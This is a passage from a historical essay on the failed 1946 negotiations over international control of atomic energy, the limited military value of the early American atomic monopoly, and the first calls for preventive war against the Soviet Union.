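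The consultants began by looking for a workable system of inspection but concluded unanimously that inspection alone could not provide security. Making nuclear fuel for peaceful use involves mostly the same steps as making a bomb. A government that promised to use uranium only for peaceful purposes would still have the mines, enrichment plants and reactors, and its neighbours could rely only on its promise. Inspectors would have to follow the material through every stage and judge what the owners meant to do with it. The consultants cited an estimate that a single enrichment plant of one type would need 300 inspectors. These inspectors would have to check people as well as meters and accounts, question them regardless of rank, and keep track of where scientists and probably students were working. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

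They also doubted that capable people would want to be inspectors. An inspectorate that did no research of its own would fall behind, and its staff would not know how to look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. More inspectors would not have solved the deepest problem. As long as each nation ran its own plants, a government that suspected a neighbour of secretly arming would be tempted to do the same.

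The consultants proposed changing what counted as a violation. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, and would run the mines, the refineries, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium. It would also do all research on atomic explosives. Any uranium mine in other hands would then be illegal, whatever its owner intended. An inspector would only have to show that the mine existed, which is far easier than proving that someone is misusing a lawful one. The plan depended on the fact that uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, so whoever controlled it could control every later stage of production.

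Governments and companies would keep the safer work. They could make radioactive materials for medicine and industry, operate small research reactors, and eventually generate electricity with fuel leased from the Authority. The Authority would first "denature" this fuel by mixing in material that made it useless for bombs unless someone separated it out, which would be difficult and conspicuous. Because the Authority would also be a leading research body, its staff could visit national laboratories to offer engineering advice, and would notice anything odd while there. If the Authority suspected a hidden plant, it might take its evidence to an international court and ask for access.

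Parts of this scheme relied on forecasts that were not borne out. Wu, writing 25 years later, found that nobody had yet shown that denaturing worked, and Summerscales notes that by the 1950s uranium had proved too plentiful for anyone to control every mine. But the experts did not know this in 1946, and the negotiations failed for other reasons.

Barnard and colleagues wrote that if all the plants were in the United States, other nations could find security only in "our own peaceful purposes" or in secret atomic projects of their own. They therefore proposed that the Authority spread its plants and stockpiles among several countries so that none had an advantage. The Authority could not defend these sites, and a government could seize the ones on its soil. But everyone would see the seizure, and other countries could take over the plants on their own territory. Wu reports the board's estimate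 that the offender would then need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat. Once fully working, the scheme would have largely removed the Soviet Union's need to trust American intentions.

Reaching that point would have taken years, and the consultants had wanted to say little about the transition. In Wu's account, Bush, Conant and Groves made them add a chapter on it. Bush pointed out that the American army was going home while the Soviet Union kept its large forces, so that giving up the monopoly in one step would leave the Soviets stronger. Groves wanted the public to see where it would stand "if someone suddenly doublecrossed them". The consultants worried about writing distrust of the Soviet Union into the plan, but they agreed because someone else would otherwise have written the chapter.

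The new chapter assured Americans that atomic plants would remain in the United States during the transition, so that if the plan broke down the country would be "in a favorable position". Acheson's covering letter added that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when it made the proposal, or even when the Authority opened. The United States would release information in steps, with the design of the bomb last. The committee thought that the first disclosures might cut up to a year from the five a well-equipped rival would need. These terms would have reassured nervous senators, but the State Department published the report in March 1946, and Soviet officials could read the same passages as a promise that the Americans would stay ahead while the plan was in doubt.

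### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Baruch to present the American case largely because Congress trusted him. Wu recounts that the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm Baruch without a hearing, after receiving written assurance that the United States would disclose nothing without safeguards and agree to nothing without Congress's consent. Baruch brought in bankers and a mining engineer. The members of the Acheson and Lilienthal groups declined to keep working under him, partly so that they could disagree with him in public.

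At the commission's first meeting, on 14 June 1946, Baruch proposed keeping the international Authority and most of its powers. After mining executives lobbied him, he weakened its control over the mines by proposing that it have "dominion" over raw materials, which could mean something less than ownership. His more important changes concerned punishment and the veto.

The consultants had deliberately left out punishment. They regarded their plan as a warning system and assumed that a serious violation would probably lead to war whatever the treaty said. Baruch thought that a warning of three months to a year was worth little, and that the public ought to know this. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences that included possessing a bomb or material for one, and seizing the Authority's plants. The Acheson and Lilienthal groups both unanimously opposed the idea. General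 Dwight Eisenhower and Admiral Chester Nimitz also had doubts when Baruch consulted the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but Truman approved the punishment provision.

Baruch also told the commission that no veto must protect a country that broke its word on atomic energy. His delegation argued that countries would give up the veto voluntarily, by signing the treaty, and only on this subject. But the American government had insisted on a veto when it helped draft the United Nations Charter a year earlier, because it would not let other countries send American troops into action. In 1948 a Senate committee reported that all the great powers still felt this way. It is also hard to see what removing the veto would have achieved, since punishing the Soviet Union would have meant fighting it, and the Charter already allowed countries to defend themselves against an armed attack without waiting for the Security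 Council. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a State Department official involved in the early arms control talks, thought the demand let Moscow oppose the plan "for the wrong reason". Soviet diplomats could defend the Charter and avoid discussing whether foreigners might enter their country.

Baruch said least about the stages in which control would take effect. The treaty would lay them down, and the United States would yield authority over its own programme "to the extent required by each stage". Once the Authority was working, the Americans would stop making bombs and dispose of those they had. In a July memorandum, the Americans said that the treaty should specify when atomic weapons became illegal, but their delegation never proposed a date. The Columbia Journalism School's *1946* lists the terms that the majority later backed, under which the commission would decide when each stage was complete.

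### Who would have had to go first

Gromyko replied on 19 June with a three-page proposal, the United Nations' *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). It would have banned the production and use of atomic weapons and required their destruction within three months. He also proposed two committees, one on exchanging scientific information and the other on ways of making countries comply. He rejected any change to the veto, and in July he said that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts".

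Gromyko was vaguer about enforcement. In late July, according to Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*, he said that each nation would punish violators within its own borders. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, answered by listing earlier bans that countries had broken, starting with the ban on poisoning wells. Within days Gromyko complained of a misunderstanding. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported on 31 July that he now said the Security Council could also impose sanctions. But he said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

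| Question | American plan | Soviet proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Who disarms first? | All countries accept international control; the United States disposes of its bombs at a later stage, with no date set | The United States, within three months; countries then agree on control |
| Who runs the dangerous plants? | The international Authority | National governments |
| Who inspects? | The Authority's staff, with free access to every member country | Nobody named in June 1946; from November, special bodies under the Security Council |
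| Who punishes? | The Security Council, by majority vote | Each government under its own laws, and the Security Council |
| Who can block punishment? | No country | Any permanent member of the Security Council |

If both governments had signed the American plan in good faith at the start of 1947, the Authority would have begun by surveying the world's uranium and thorium. Foreign geologists would have travelled through the Soviet Union, with the right to return. As the Authority took over the mines, national mining would have become illegal. The same rule would have affected the two countries very differently, because the United States already had bombs, working plants and a stock of material. The Soviet Union would have had to surrender its ore, abandon its bomb project and give up its veto over punishment while the United States kept its bombs. In return it would at first have received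 scientific information, much of which its spies had already supplied. The Americans would have given up their bombs near the end, after a commission in which they could usually count on ten of the twelve votes had declared the earlier stages complete.

If the plan for international control had broken down halfway through, the Soviet Union would have been worse off than if it had never signed. It could have reopened its mines, but it would have lost years of work on its own bomb and could not have undone what foreigners had learned by seeing the country. Wu quotes the historian Adam Ulam's view that Stalin's government counted Western ignorance of Soviet weakness among its greatest assets.

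Gromyko's proposal put the early risk on the United States, which would have destroyed its bombs in return for a promise to discuss control afterwards. The Soviet side admitted that nobody could guarantee a second agreement. The Americans would have had no way to find out whether the Soviet Union had a secret bomb project, which it did. By April 1946 the US Army had discharged nearly seven million men, while large Soviet forces remained in Europe. Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm against it.

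The American sacrifice would have been easier to reverse, however. The United States would have kept its factories, its trained staff and the nuclear material from the dismantled bombs, which even the Soviet delegates did not want to destroy. It could have made new bombs, and the danger lay in what might happen before it did. The Soviet proposal therefore also offered the Soviet Union little protection. Without inspectors, Moscow could not have known whether the Americans had hidden some bombs or were building more. When the delegates argued about this in 1947, they could not agree on what "destruction" meant.

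*The Baruch Plan*, a chapter by the Department of Energy's historians, describes another objection from Soviet diplomats, that negotiations could not be fair while one side could use its atomic monopoly to coerce the others into accepting its plan. The Americans could reply that if they gave up the bomb first, they would have nothing to bargain with. Both points were reasonable, and neither government suggested a way to address the other's.

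### What Stalin approved in private

In 2020 the Wilson Center published cables between Molotov and Stalin from Stalin's files. Holloway's introduction to them, *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, describes a letter that Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, sent to Molotov and Beria on 12 October 1946. Skobeltsyn wrote that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and that its position was weak because it seemed to oppose the whole idea of verification. Just over two weeks later, Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. Holloway suspects that the two events were connected.

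On 29 October, in a General Assembly speech he had cleared with Stalin, Molotov called the Baruch Plan a device for keeping the American monopoly. He warned that one side's atomic bombs might be met with atomic bombs from the other, "and perhaps something else". He also made a four-point proposal for reducing armaments and banning the military use of atomic energy. The Americans pointed out that it did not provide for international control, so on 7 November Molotov asked Stalin to let him add a fifth point, which would create permanent control within the Security Council system and special bodies to carry out inspections. Stalin agreed two days later, commenting only that the inspectors for ordinary arms reductions should be separate from those for atomic energy, because the first job would be temporary and the second permanent. In December a committee of the General Assembly unanimously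 adopted a resolution on arms reduction that contained most of the language Molotov wanted.

The cables show that Stalin accepted inspectors in principle within two days and thought about the details. But he accepted them inside a system where he had a veto, and Molotov asked for them because American criticism was hurting the Soviet case. The Department of Energy's history describes a private conversation from the same weeks. In October, the Soviet diplomat Arkady Sobolev told Baruch's aide Franklin Lindsay that his government was not interested in the American proposals and wanted "freedom to pursue its own policies" without outside interference. Lindsay concluded that the Russians would not accept inspection even if the United States stopped making bombs. Holloway thinks Stalin and Molotov took the negotiations seriously without necessarily believing that agreement was possible or even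 desirable. They wanted to deny the United States any political gain from the bomb, and to do that they needed a coherent alternative.

At the end of December the commission approved a report based largely on the American plan, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Baruch resigned, and the Security Council sent the matter back for more work. During 1947 the Soviet delegation offered periodic inspections of plants that governments had declared, but it would not allow inspectors to live permanently in a country, and by the majority's account it almost ignored the problem of undeclared plants. American officials dismissed the offer as mainly "bookkeeping and reports". In September 1947 the commission approved a second report, again with ten votes in favour, but this time the Soviet Union voted against it. In May 1948 the commission announced that it had reached an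 impasse, and that summer the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the commission's reports.

The negotiators also discussed quotas, which would fix by treaty how much nuclear material and how many plants each country could have on its soil, so that none would gain much by seizing them. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* summarises a November 1948 draft directive to the Soviet delegation that dismissed quotas as useless unless countries also banned atomic weapons. The British and Americans disagreed. Two and a half years after Gromyko's first speech, the two sides were still arguing about which step should come first.

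### Was the American offer sincere?

The consultants meant what they wrote. They stated that by the time their plan was fully working, the United States would have lost nearly everything that set it apart in atomic energy, including its legal ownership of bombs. Congress also made some allowance for this in the Atomic Energy Act, passed in the summer of 1946, which provided that an international agreement on atomic energy, once approved, would override any conflicting part of the law. Even Truman's remark about the gun is consistent with a sincere but conditional offer, since he was saying when he would disarm as well as when he would not.

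The case against the government as a whole is stronger than the case against the consultants. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up any hope it had of international control. If they are right, Baruch made his speech at about the time his own government lost that hope. The United States exploded two bombs at Bikini in July, the first less than a month after the speech. The new law forbade officials to share industrial information with any foreign country until Congress was satisfied with the safeguards. This shut out even Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. The Department of Energy's historians found that officials argued about the veto but never considered concessions on the overall proposal. Wu found that the planners had said very little about what the Soviet Union might accept. Bechhoefer wrote that by January 1947 American forces had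 shrunk so much that Soviet acceptance of the plan would have left the United States "naked".

Oppenheimer, who had done more than anyone to shape the original scheme, later described Baruch's version as a negotiating position rather than a basis for agreement. Summerscales reports that he also criticised American politicians for preaching openness while guarding their secrets, and for leaving the matter to United Nations committees instead of dealing directly with the Soviet leadership. Stimson had recommended a similar direct approach in 1945.

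Most likely, the offer was sincere but few of the people in charge of it were willing to take a risk for it. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that coalitions for international control contain people with different motives, some of them cynical. Lilienthal's consultants wanted to end the rivalry, Groves wanted to be safe if the plan failed, and Baruch wanted an agreement with penalties. All of them could support a plan in which the United States gave up its bombs last. A government determined to keep its monopoly could have supported it too, while expecting the Soviet Union to refuse. Moscow would have found it very hard to tell a sincere offer from a cynical one. A date for ending bomb production would have helped, but the Americans never offered one.

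### Would Stalin have accepted any offer?

Some historians have thought a better offer might have worked. Joseph Lieberman, whose history of the negotiations Wu relies on heavily, suggested that Stalin might have accepted foreign inspectors if the United States had recognised Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere. Wu replies that nobody can prove or disprove this. Bechhoefer pointed to a Soviet amendment of 1947 that would have let the control body take some decisions by majority vote. The Americans could have asked which decisions the Soviets had in mind and moved the argument from the Security Council veto to a less sensitive subject. Wu blames Baruch's stubbornness for the missed chance, although Baruch had resigned by then. Summerscales writes that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal report before Baruch altered it.

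The features that Moscow disliked most were in the Acheson–Lilienthal plan before Baruch revised it. Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because it would let outsiders interfere in a country's internal life. Dropping Baruch's demands about punishment and the veto would have removed Gromyko's easiest objection, but the plan would still have required the Soviets to admit foreign geologists and managers and end their bomb project. There is no sign that Stalin slowed that project for the negotiations. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes, any of which might have been enough.

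Looking back after forty years, Gromyko said he was certain that "Stalin would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb", and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Gromyko's memory may have been faulty after so long, and as the Soviet negotiator he had a reason to present the failure as nobody's fault. But he knew the negotiations first-hand, and his account fits both the August decree and Sobolev's remark to Lindsay. His second point also makes the two disputes harder to separate. If Stalin refused partly because he expected Truman to keep the bomb, then American conduct mattered, and an early, direct approach of the kind Stimson wanted might have changed that expectation. It would have had to change it a great deal, because Stalin would have been stopping work on a weapon that the Americans would still have known how to make after destroying all their bombs.

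## 1945–1949: what the monopoly could do and what it gained

The United States still had its bombs when the talks on international control collapsed. It had about nine when Baruch addressed the United Nations in June 1946, and about 50 when Soviet forces closed the land routes to Berlin two years later. These were too few to impose its will on the Soviet Union, so its advantage was not decisive. Whether the advantage was enough to win smaller concessions, or to keep the Red Army out of Western Europe, is harder to settle.

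### Counting the bombs

The official figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The last column of the table gives higher figures from the *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group.

| Year | Official stockpile | Built | Retired | NRDC, end of year |
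|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 6 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 3 | 235 |

Some accounts, including Carnegie Quarterly, put the American stockpile in 1948 at 56 bombs instead of 50. The higher number is probably the total before retirements. According to the official table, the United States had 13 bombs in 1947, built 43 more, and then retired six.

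NRDC's figures differ from the official ones because they are for December, while the official counts from 1946 onwards appear to be for the end of June. Norris, Cochran and Arkin's *History of the Nuclear Stockpile* gives that date for the total of 13. Each NRDC figure is the midpoint of two successive official figures, rounded up where necessary, so NRDC seems to have estimated the December totals by averaging. Its 110 for 1948, for example, is midway between 50 and 170. In both series, the stockpile was tiny until 1948 and then grew very quickly.

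Even the lower figures overstate the arsenal, because they count only cores of plutonium and uranium. A bomb also needed precisely shaped blocks of high explosive to crush the core and an initiator to start the chain reaction. Norris and colleagues explain that usable explosive castings were scarce until April 1947. That spring the United States probably had the parts for about seven bombs, none of them assembled. The Mark III, which then went into production, was too heavy for a practical weapon, took a long time to put together and had a weak tail. When Truman learned the true state of the stockpile in 1947, one person in the room thought he "looked grim and gray", according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). Defeating the Soviet Union would have taken an estimated 400 bombs.

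Better design accounts for much of the stockpile's later growth. By the end of 1947 the Americans were making cores that combined scarce plutonium with more plentiful enriched uranium. Tests in the Pacific in the spring of 1948 showed that a more efficient arrangement of the core worked. Production of the Mark IV, the first mass-produced bomb, began in March 1949, shortly before the monopoly ended.

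### Crews, bombers, bases and targets

Assembling a bomb took specialists, and many of the wartime specialists had gone home. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's official history, *Defense's Nuclear Agency, 1947–1997*, Groves set up a special engineer battalion at Sandia Base in New Mexico in 1946 to learn the work. He wanted enough men for three assembly teams. The scientists doubted that soldiers could do it, so the officers largely taught themselves from manuals. Some of them tried to free stuck blocks of high explosive with gasoline, until an expert from Los Alamos arrived and ordered everyone out of the building. By the end of June 1947, the battalion had still not held a proper trial assembly or a joint exercise with the air force.

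Only specially modified B-29 bombers could carry the bomb. The army created the Strategic Air Command for long-range bombing in March 1946, and Battle's essay *Atomic Cowboys* (2026) reports that the command had 22 of these bombers in 1947. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that took over the programme in January 1947, held the bombs and told few officers anything about them. Curtis LeMay took charge of the command in October 1948 and dismissed its senior staff, but in 1949 only 44 per cent of its aircraft were ready for combat.

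The B-29 could not fly from the United States to the Soviet Union and back, so an attack needed overseas bases. Crews would have had to disassemble the bombs, fly them abroad in transport aircraft and reassemble them on arrival. According to Battle, the area around Cairo and Suez had only one runway long enough for a B-29, and planners were not sure it would bear a fully loaded one. They rated the runways available in Britain "inadequate for the B-29". For some targets, the air force quietly expected its crews to fly one-way missions.

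The crews might also have failed to find their targets. By 1947 the air planners had listed more than 5,000 targets, most of them Soviet industrial sites, but their photographs and maps were old and often wrong. They relied heavily on interviews with German and Japanese veterans. Admiral Louis Denfeld, the head of the navy, complained in October 1948 that the air force meant to send unescorted bombers through strong defences to targets "whose locations are not accurately known". Denfeld was not a neutral judge, because the navy was competing with the air force for money. But a Pentagon evaluation group reached a similar view in February 1950. It found that the bomber force could fly only a third of the missions in the current war plan, and estimated that it would lose half its aircraft in daylight raids or a third at night.

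### What the war plans expected

*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) shows that American planners at first treated the atomic bomb as a more powerful way of doing what bombers had done to Germany and Japan, not as a change in the nature of war. They planned to destroy the industries that supplied the Soviet armed forces and expected the will to fight to collapse as a result. An air plan of October 1946 targeted oil because 17 cities accounted for two-thirds of Soviet production. In 1948, planners working on a plan called Crankshaft considered attacking the population directly to break its will, but drew back because they did not understand how killing civilians would affect morale. The planners knew that even attacks on urban industry would kill great numbers of civilians, and they counted this as a bonus.

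| Plan | Atomic attack | Official stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| First joint plan, 1946 | 196 bombs on 20 cities | 9 in mid-1946 |
| Broiler, late 1947 | 34 bombs on 24 cities, including seven on Moscow | 13 in mid-1947 |
| Trojan, January 1949 | 133 or 147 bombs on 70 cities | 170 in mid-1949 |
| Offtackle, late 1949 | 220 bombs on 104 cities in the first stage | 170 in mid-1949 |

The figures for the first plan and the lower figure for Trojan come from the Air & Space Forces Association's *The Early War Plans* (2012), and the rest from Battle. Secrecy partly explains the gap between the columns. The planners in 1946 had no reliable information about the stockpile and assumed it was large, and Broiler's planners expected to have at least 100 bombs. The stockpile began to approach the planners' earlier requirements only in 1949, and by then those requirements had risen.

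All of these plans assumed that the Soviet Union would attack first. Gentile argues that the planners were thinking about how to win a war and gave little thought to preventing one. That is true of most of what he quotes, but Trojan warns that the Kremlin might miscalculate and start a war if it had "the slightest doubt" that the United States would use the bomb.

In the spring of 1949 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, asked a committee chaired by Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the air force what an attack on the 70 cities would achieve. Its report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), lists six members, two from each service, so no service could easily dismiss it as a rival's work. The committee concluded that the bombs would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry and kill as many as 2.7 million people. But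 it did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, its leaders to lose control of the country, or the Red Army's first advance into Western Europe and the Middle East to be seriously slowed. The committee wrote that the bombing might even "unify the people, and increase their will to fight" (quoted in Gentile). It still wanted to use the bomb early, since nothing else could do serious damage quickly.

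The Harmon report is the best contemporary evidence that the American advantage was not decisive. It was written three months before the first Soviet test, when the American stockpile was larger than at any earlier point in the monopoly, and it assumes that the bombers would reach their targets. Even so, senior American officers expected the atomic attack to be the start of a long war.

### The Red Army as a counterweight

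The Soviet Union could not strike American cities, but its army was close to the countries the United States most wanted to protect. In a 1946 plan called Pincher, American planners counted 113 Soviet divisions and 84 from Soviet allies against 17 Western ones. By 1948, Battle writes, the estimate had risen to 175 Soviet and 75 East European divisions against fewer than 20 Western ones.

The planners had no hope of holding the continent against such numbers. Under Halfmoon, the emergency plan of spring 1948, Western troops would retreat to the Rhine, resist for as long as they could and then leave through French and Italian ports. The atomic attack would begin about 15 days into the war, from Britain, the Middle East and Okinawa. An invasion of Europe would come later, so a French or Dutch government could expect its country to be occupied before it was liberated a second time.

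If the United States had threatened to bomb Moscow, Stalin could have answered by threatening Paris. This resembled mutual vulnerability, in which each side can do unacceptable harm to the other even after being attacked, except that America's allies would have suffered most of the Western losses. The estimates of Soviet strength were probably too high. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in *Stalin's Postwar Army Reappraised* (1982) that only about a third of the 175 divisions were at full strength and much of the army's transport still relied on horses. But American planners believed the higher figures, so the Red Army restrained Washington whether or not it could have reached the English Channel.

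The American bomb and the Red Army also made each other look more threatening. The Americans relied on the bomb because they could not match the Red Army, and each new bomb gave Stalin another reason to keep his divisions in Germany. This could have happened even if neither government had aggressive plans.

### The negotiations of 1945

No American official is known to have made a formal atomic threat in the negotiations of 1945. The closest thing to one was a joke at the London meeting in September, when Byrnes reportedly told Molotov that he would "pull an atomic bomb out of my hip pocket" if the Soviets did not stop stalling. Molotov laughed and made no concessions afterwards.

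Two earlier episodes look more like gains from the monopoly. On 16 August, a week after Nagasaki, Stalin asked Truman to let Soviet troops occupy the northern half of Hokkaido, one of Japan's main islands. Truman refused, and Stalin called off a planned landing. Later that month, the Soviet authorities in Bulgaria allowed the government to postpone an election that the United States and Britain objected to. In both cases Stalin gave way within three weeks of Hiroshima, before he had settled on his policy of showing no sign of being intimidated.

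The bomb may have made Stalin cautious, but he had other reasons to yield. The Yalta agreement had not promised him any part of Hokkaido, and he would have had to land troops there against the wishes of an ally whose forces were about to occupy Japan. In Bulgaria he gave up very little, since the Communists kept control and won the election when it was held in November. If atomic diplomacy won these concessions, they were small, and they had stopped by the London conference.

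### Iran in 1946

British and Soviet troops occupied Iran in 1941 to keep it out of German hands and to secure a supply route. A 1942 treaty required them to leave within six months of the end of the war, by 2 March 1946. The British left on time, but Soviet troops stayed in the north, where they protected separatist governments in Azerbaijan and the Kurdish region while Moscow pressed Iran for an oil concession.

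Truman claimed at a press conference in 1952 that he had forced Soviet troops out of Iran with an ultimatum, but his staff explained the same day that he had used the word loosely. Many years later, Senator Henry Jackson passed on a version in which Truman told the Soviet ambassador that he would drop the bomb if the troops did not leave. Historians have found no record of either threat. The surviving documents show that the United States made diplomatic protests and supported Iran's complaint to the Security Council, where Byrnes argued the case in person. The United States had fewer than ten bombs at the time.

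In late March Moscow announced that its troops would leave Iran within about six weeks, and they were gone by early May. Moscow had secured the agreement of Iran's prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, to a joint oil company with a Soviet majority stake, subject to approval by the Iranian parliament. On 8 May Stalin explained the withdrawal in a letter to Jafar Pishevari, the leader of the Azerbaijani separatists. If Soviet troops stayed in Iran, he wrote, the British and Americans could justify keeping theirs in Egypt, Greece, China and elsewhere. He did not mention the bomb, but he was making excuses to a client he was about to abandon and would not have admitted to fear. Still, his explanation fits the timing of the oil agreement and Soviet propaganda of the period, which attacked Western bases abroad.

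In December 1946 the Iranian army retook Azerbaijan, and in October 1947 parliament rejected the proposed Soviet-Iranian oil company. Stalin accepted both losses without sending his troops back. His restraint is better evidence for the bomb's influence than Truman's stories, since a leader with nothing to fear from the United States might have sent them. But it shows at most that Stalin did not think northern Iran was worth a crisis with the Americans, who would have been formidable opponents even without atomic weapons.

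### Berlin and the B-29s

The Berlin crisis began after the United States, Britain and France decided to form a West German state and introduced a new currency in their zones. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals to the Western sectors of Berlin, hoping to reverse those decisions or push the Western powers out. The Western powers began supplying their sectors by air.

In July 1948 the United States moved about 60 B-29s to bases in Britain. Officials called the move routine training but let newspapers infer that the planes were atomic bombers, since a B-29 had bombed Hiroshima. None of these planes could carry an atomic bomb. The bombers modified to do so stayed in the United States, as did all the bombs. If Truman had wanted to send atomic weapons, the air force would have needed transport aircraft that were busy carrying coal and flour to Berlin. The Air & Space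 Forces Association notes that until September planners did not know whether the president would authorise using the bomb in a crisis.

Stalin kept up the blockade for another ten months. He lifted it on 12 May 1949, after the airlift had supplied the city through the winter and a Western embargo had hurt the economy of the Soviet zone. In return he got a meeting of foreign ministers, which changed nothing. The airlift and the embargo explain his retreat better than the bombers, which had been in place since the previous summer.

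The evidence that the bombers deterred Stalin is that Soviet fighters harassed the transport aircraft but did not shoot them down, though this would have been the quickest way to end the airlift. He may have held back because he feared an atomic war, or because he feared any war with the United States so soon after the war with Germany. But he had started the blockade when only the Americans had the bomb, so the monopoly did not prevent the most dangerous confrontation of the period, and at most it kept the crisis within limits.

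### Did the monopoly deter a war?

In a speech in Boston in March 1949, Winston Churchill said that without the bomb the Communists would have taken over continental Europe and London would have come under bombardment. He offered no evidence about Soviet plans. Stuart Symington, the civilian head of the air force, also argued that only fear of atomic retaliation could keep the Soviet Union from attacking, but he was asking for a larger share of the defence budget at the time.

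The American government's assessments give this view less support. In November 1948 the National Security Council, which advised the president, concluded that the Soviet Union wanted to dominate the world but was not seeking war, and that a war would most likely start through miscalculation. Gentile reports that earlier military studies had also expected Moscow to avoid a major conflict for several years. Stalin had a ruined country to rebuild and restive new allies to control. If he did not want to invade, the bomb had little to deter. But assessments made during the monopoly cannot show what he would have wanted without it.

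A more persuasive argument for the monopoly's value is that it made the Americans more confident. Truman limited the defence budget for fiscal year 1950 to about $15 billion, although the armed services had asked for $29 billion. Over the same years the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion in Marshall Plan aid, began rebuilding West Germany and, in April 1949, promised to defend its allies under the North Atlantic Treaty. Stalin had reason to resent all of this, and the Americans had only a few divisions in Europe. They could take this risk partly because they believed the bomb would make him hesitate. The belief could give them confidence even if it was wrong, and few people in Washington knew how weak the bomber force was.

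Historians who think the monopoly gained little are right that the United States won no important concession from the Soviet Union that can be confidently traced to the bomb. But the monopoly probably helped protect Western Europe's recovery, mainly by making the Americans bolder. It may also have made Stalin more careful about open war, although nobody can show that he would otherwise have started one.

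### Too weak to compel, strong enough to alarm

The economist Thomas Schelling later distinguished deterring an opponent from compelling one. A deterred opponent only has to refrain from starting something, while a compelled one has to stop or reverse what he is already doing, which usually means giving way in public. The threat also has to be believable for the matter in dispute. Stalin could believe that the United States might use the bomb if the Red Army marched on Paris, but he had no reason to believe that Truman would destroy Moscow, and lose France in the process, over the membership of the Bulgarian cabinet.

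It takes much less to alarm a rival, because a government planning for its own survival has to consider the worst that could happen, however unlikely, and one bomb could destroy the centre of a city. At a conference in September 1946, an American colonel told military planners that Japan had surrendered to a threat without knowing whether the United States had even one more bomb. Moscow knew from Fuchs that the American stockpile was small, but the number of bombs rose thirteenfold between mid-1947 and mid-1949. A Soviet planner who felt safe when the United States had 13 bombs could not assume that he would still be safe in 1952.

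Low American defence spending made this worse. Battle writes that Truman kept the defence budget down partly because he feared that rearmament would provoke the Soviet Union into war. But a small budget and a shrunken army left the United States with little to fight with except atomic bombs, so its planners relied on them more heavily every year. Truman could cite the millions of soldiers he had sent home as evidence of peaceful intentions, but keeping the bomb gave Stalin a reason to doubt them.

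Stalin's refusal to seem intimidated hurt him too. Holloway, quoted in Carnegie Quarterly, judges that it probably broke up the wartime alliance sooner than Stalin had expected. His blockade of Berlin also gave the United States a reason to station bombers in Britain. American B-29 groups kept rotating through the British bases after the blockade ended, and within a few years the aircraft there could carry atomic bombs.

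## 1945–1950: the calls for preventive war and why they were refused

While the American government used its few bombs to reassure its allies, some people in the United States and Britain wanted it to go to war with the Soviet Union before the monopoly ended. They argued that a hostile Soviet Union would have its own bombs within a few years and could then destroy American cities. In a 1946 paper that the State Department later published, the Joint Chiefs of Staff observed that atomic weapons worked best against highly developed countries with centralised industries, and that the United States was one of them. Having more bombs than the Soviet Union would not help for long. Time's *Background For War* (1950) recalled the magazine's judgement of August 1945 that 500 bombs would be as decisive as 50,000. Advocates of war reasoned that if it was coming anyway, the United States would suffer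 far less by fighting while only one side had the bomb.

This argument requires near certainty that war is coming. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, explains that the appeal of attacking early depends on how certain the enemy is to attack and how much the state gains by not waiting. Planners could estimate the gain, but nobody could calculate whether Stalin would attack the United States in 1955. Most advocates of preventive war assumed that he would, or that war would come some other way.

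Later accounts often treat the calls for preventive war as alike, although some people wanted a war, some wanted an ultimatum that might lead to one, and some were only talking in private.

| Who | When | What he proposed | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie Groves | January 1946 | Destroying any untrusted country's capacity to make atomic weapons | Official memorandum |
| Bertrand Russell | 1945–1947 | An ultimatum, which he thought would probably work | Articles and speeches |
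| Bertrand Russell | May 1948 | The same ultimatum, which he now expected to fail | Private letter |
| Winston Churchill | 1948 | A settlement on Western terms while only the West had the bomb | Speeches; more bluntly in private |
| John von Neumann | About 1950 | Bombing the Soviet Union at once | Private remark |
| Francis Matthews | August 1950 | Readiness to start a war in order to compel peace | Public speech |
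| Orvil Anderson | September 1950 | Bombing Soviet atomic plants, if ordered | Newspaper interview |

### Groves, Churchill and von Neumann

Groves put the idea of preventive attack into an official paper within five months of Hiroshima. His memorandum, listed in the State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*, argued that a truly realistic United States would let only firm and fully trusted allies have atomic weapons. If any other country began to make them, such a United States would destroy its capacity to do so before it became a threat. Groves implied that Americans were too idealistic to behave this way. He expected the Soviet Union to need many years to build a bomb, so he was not asking for a war in 1946.

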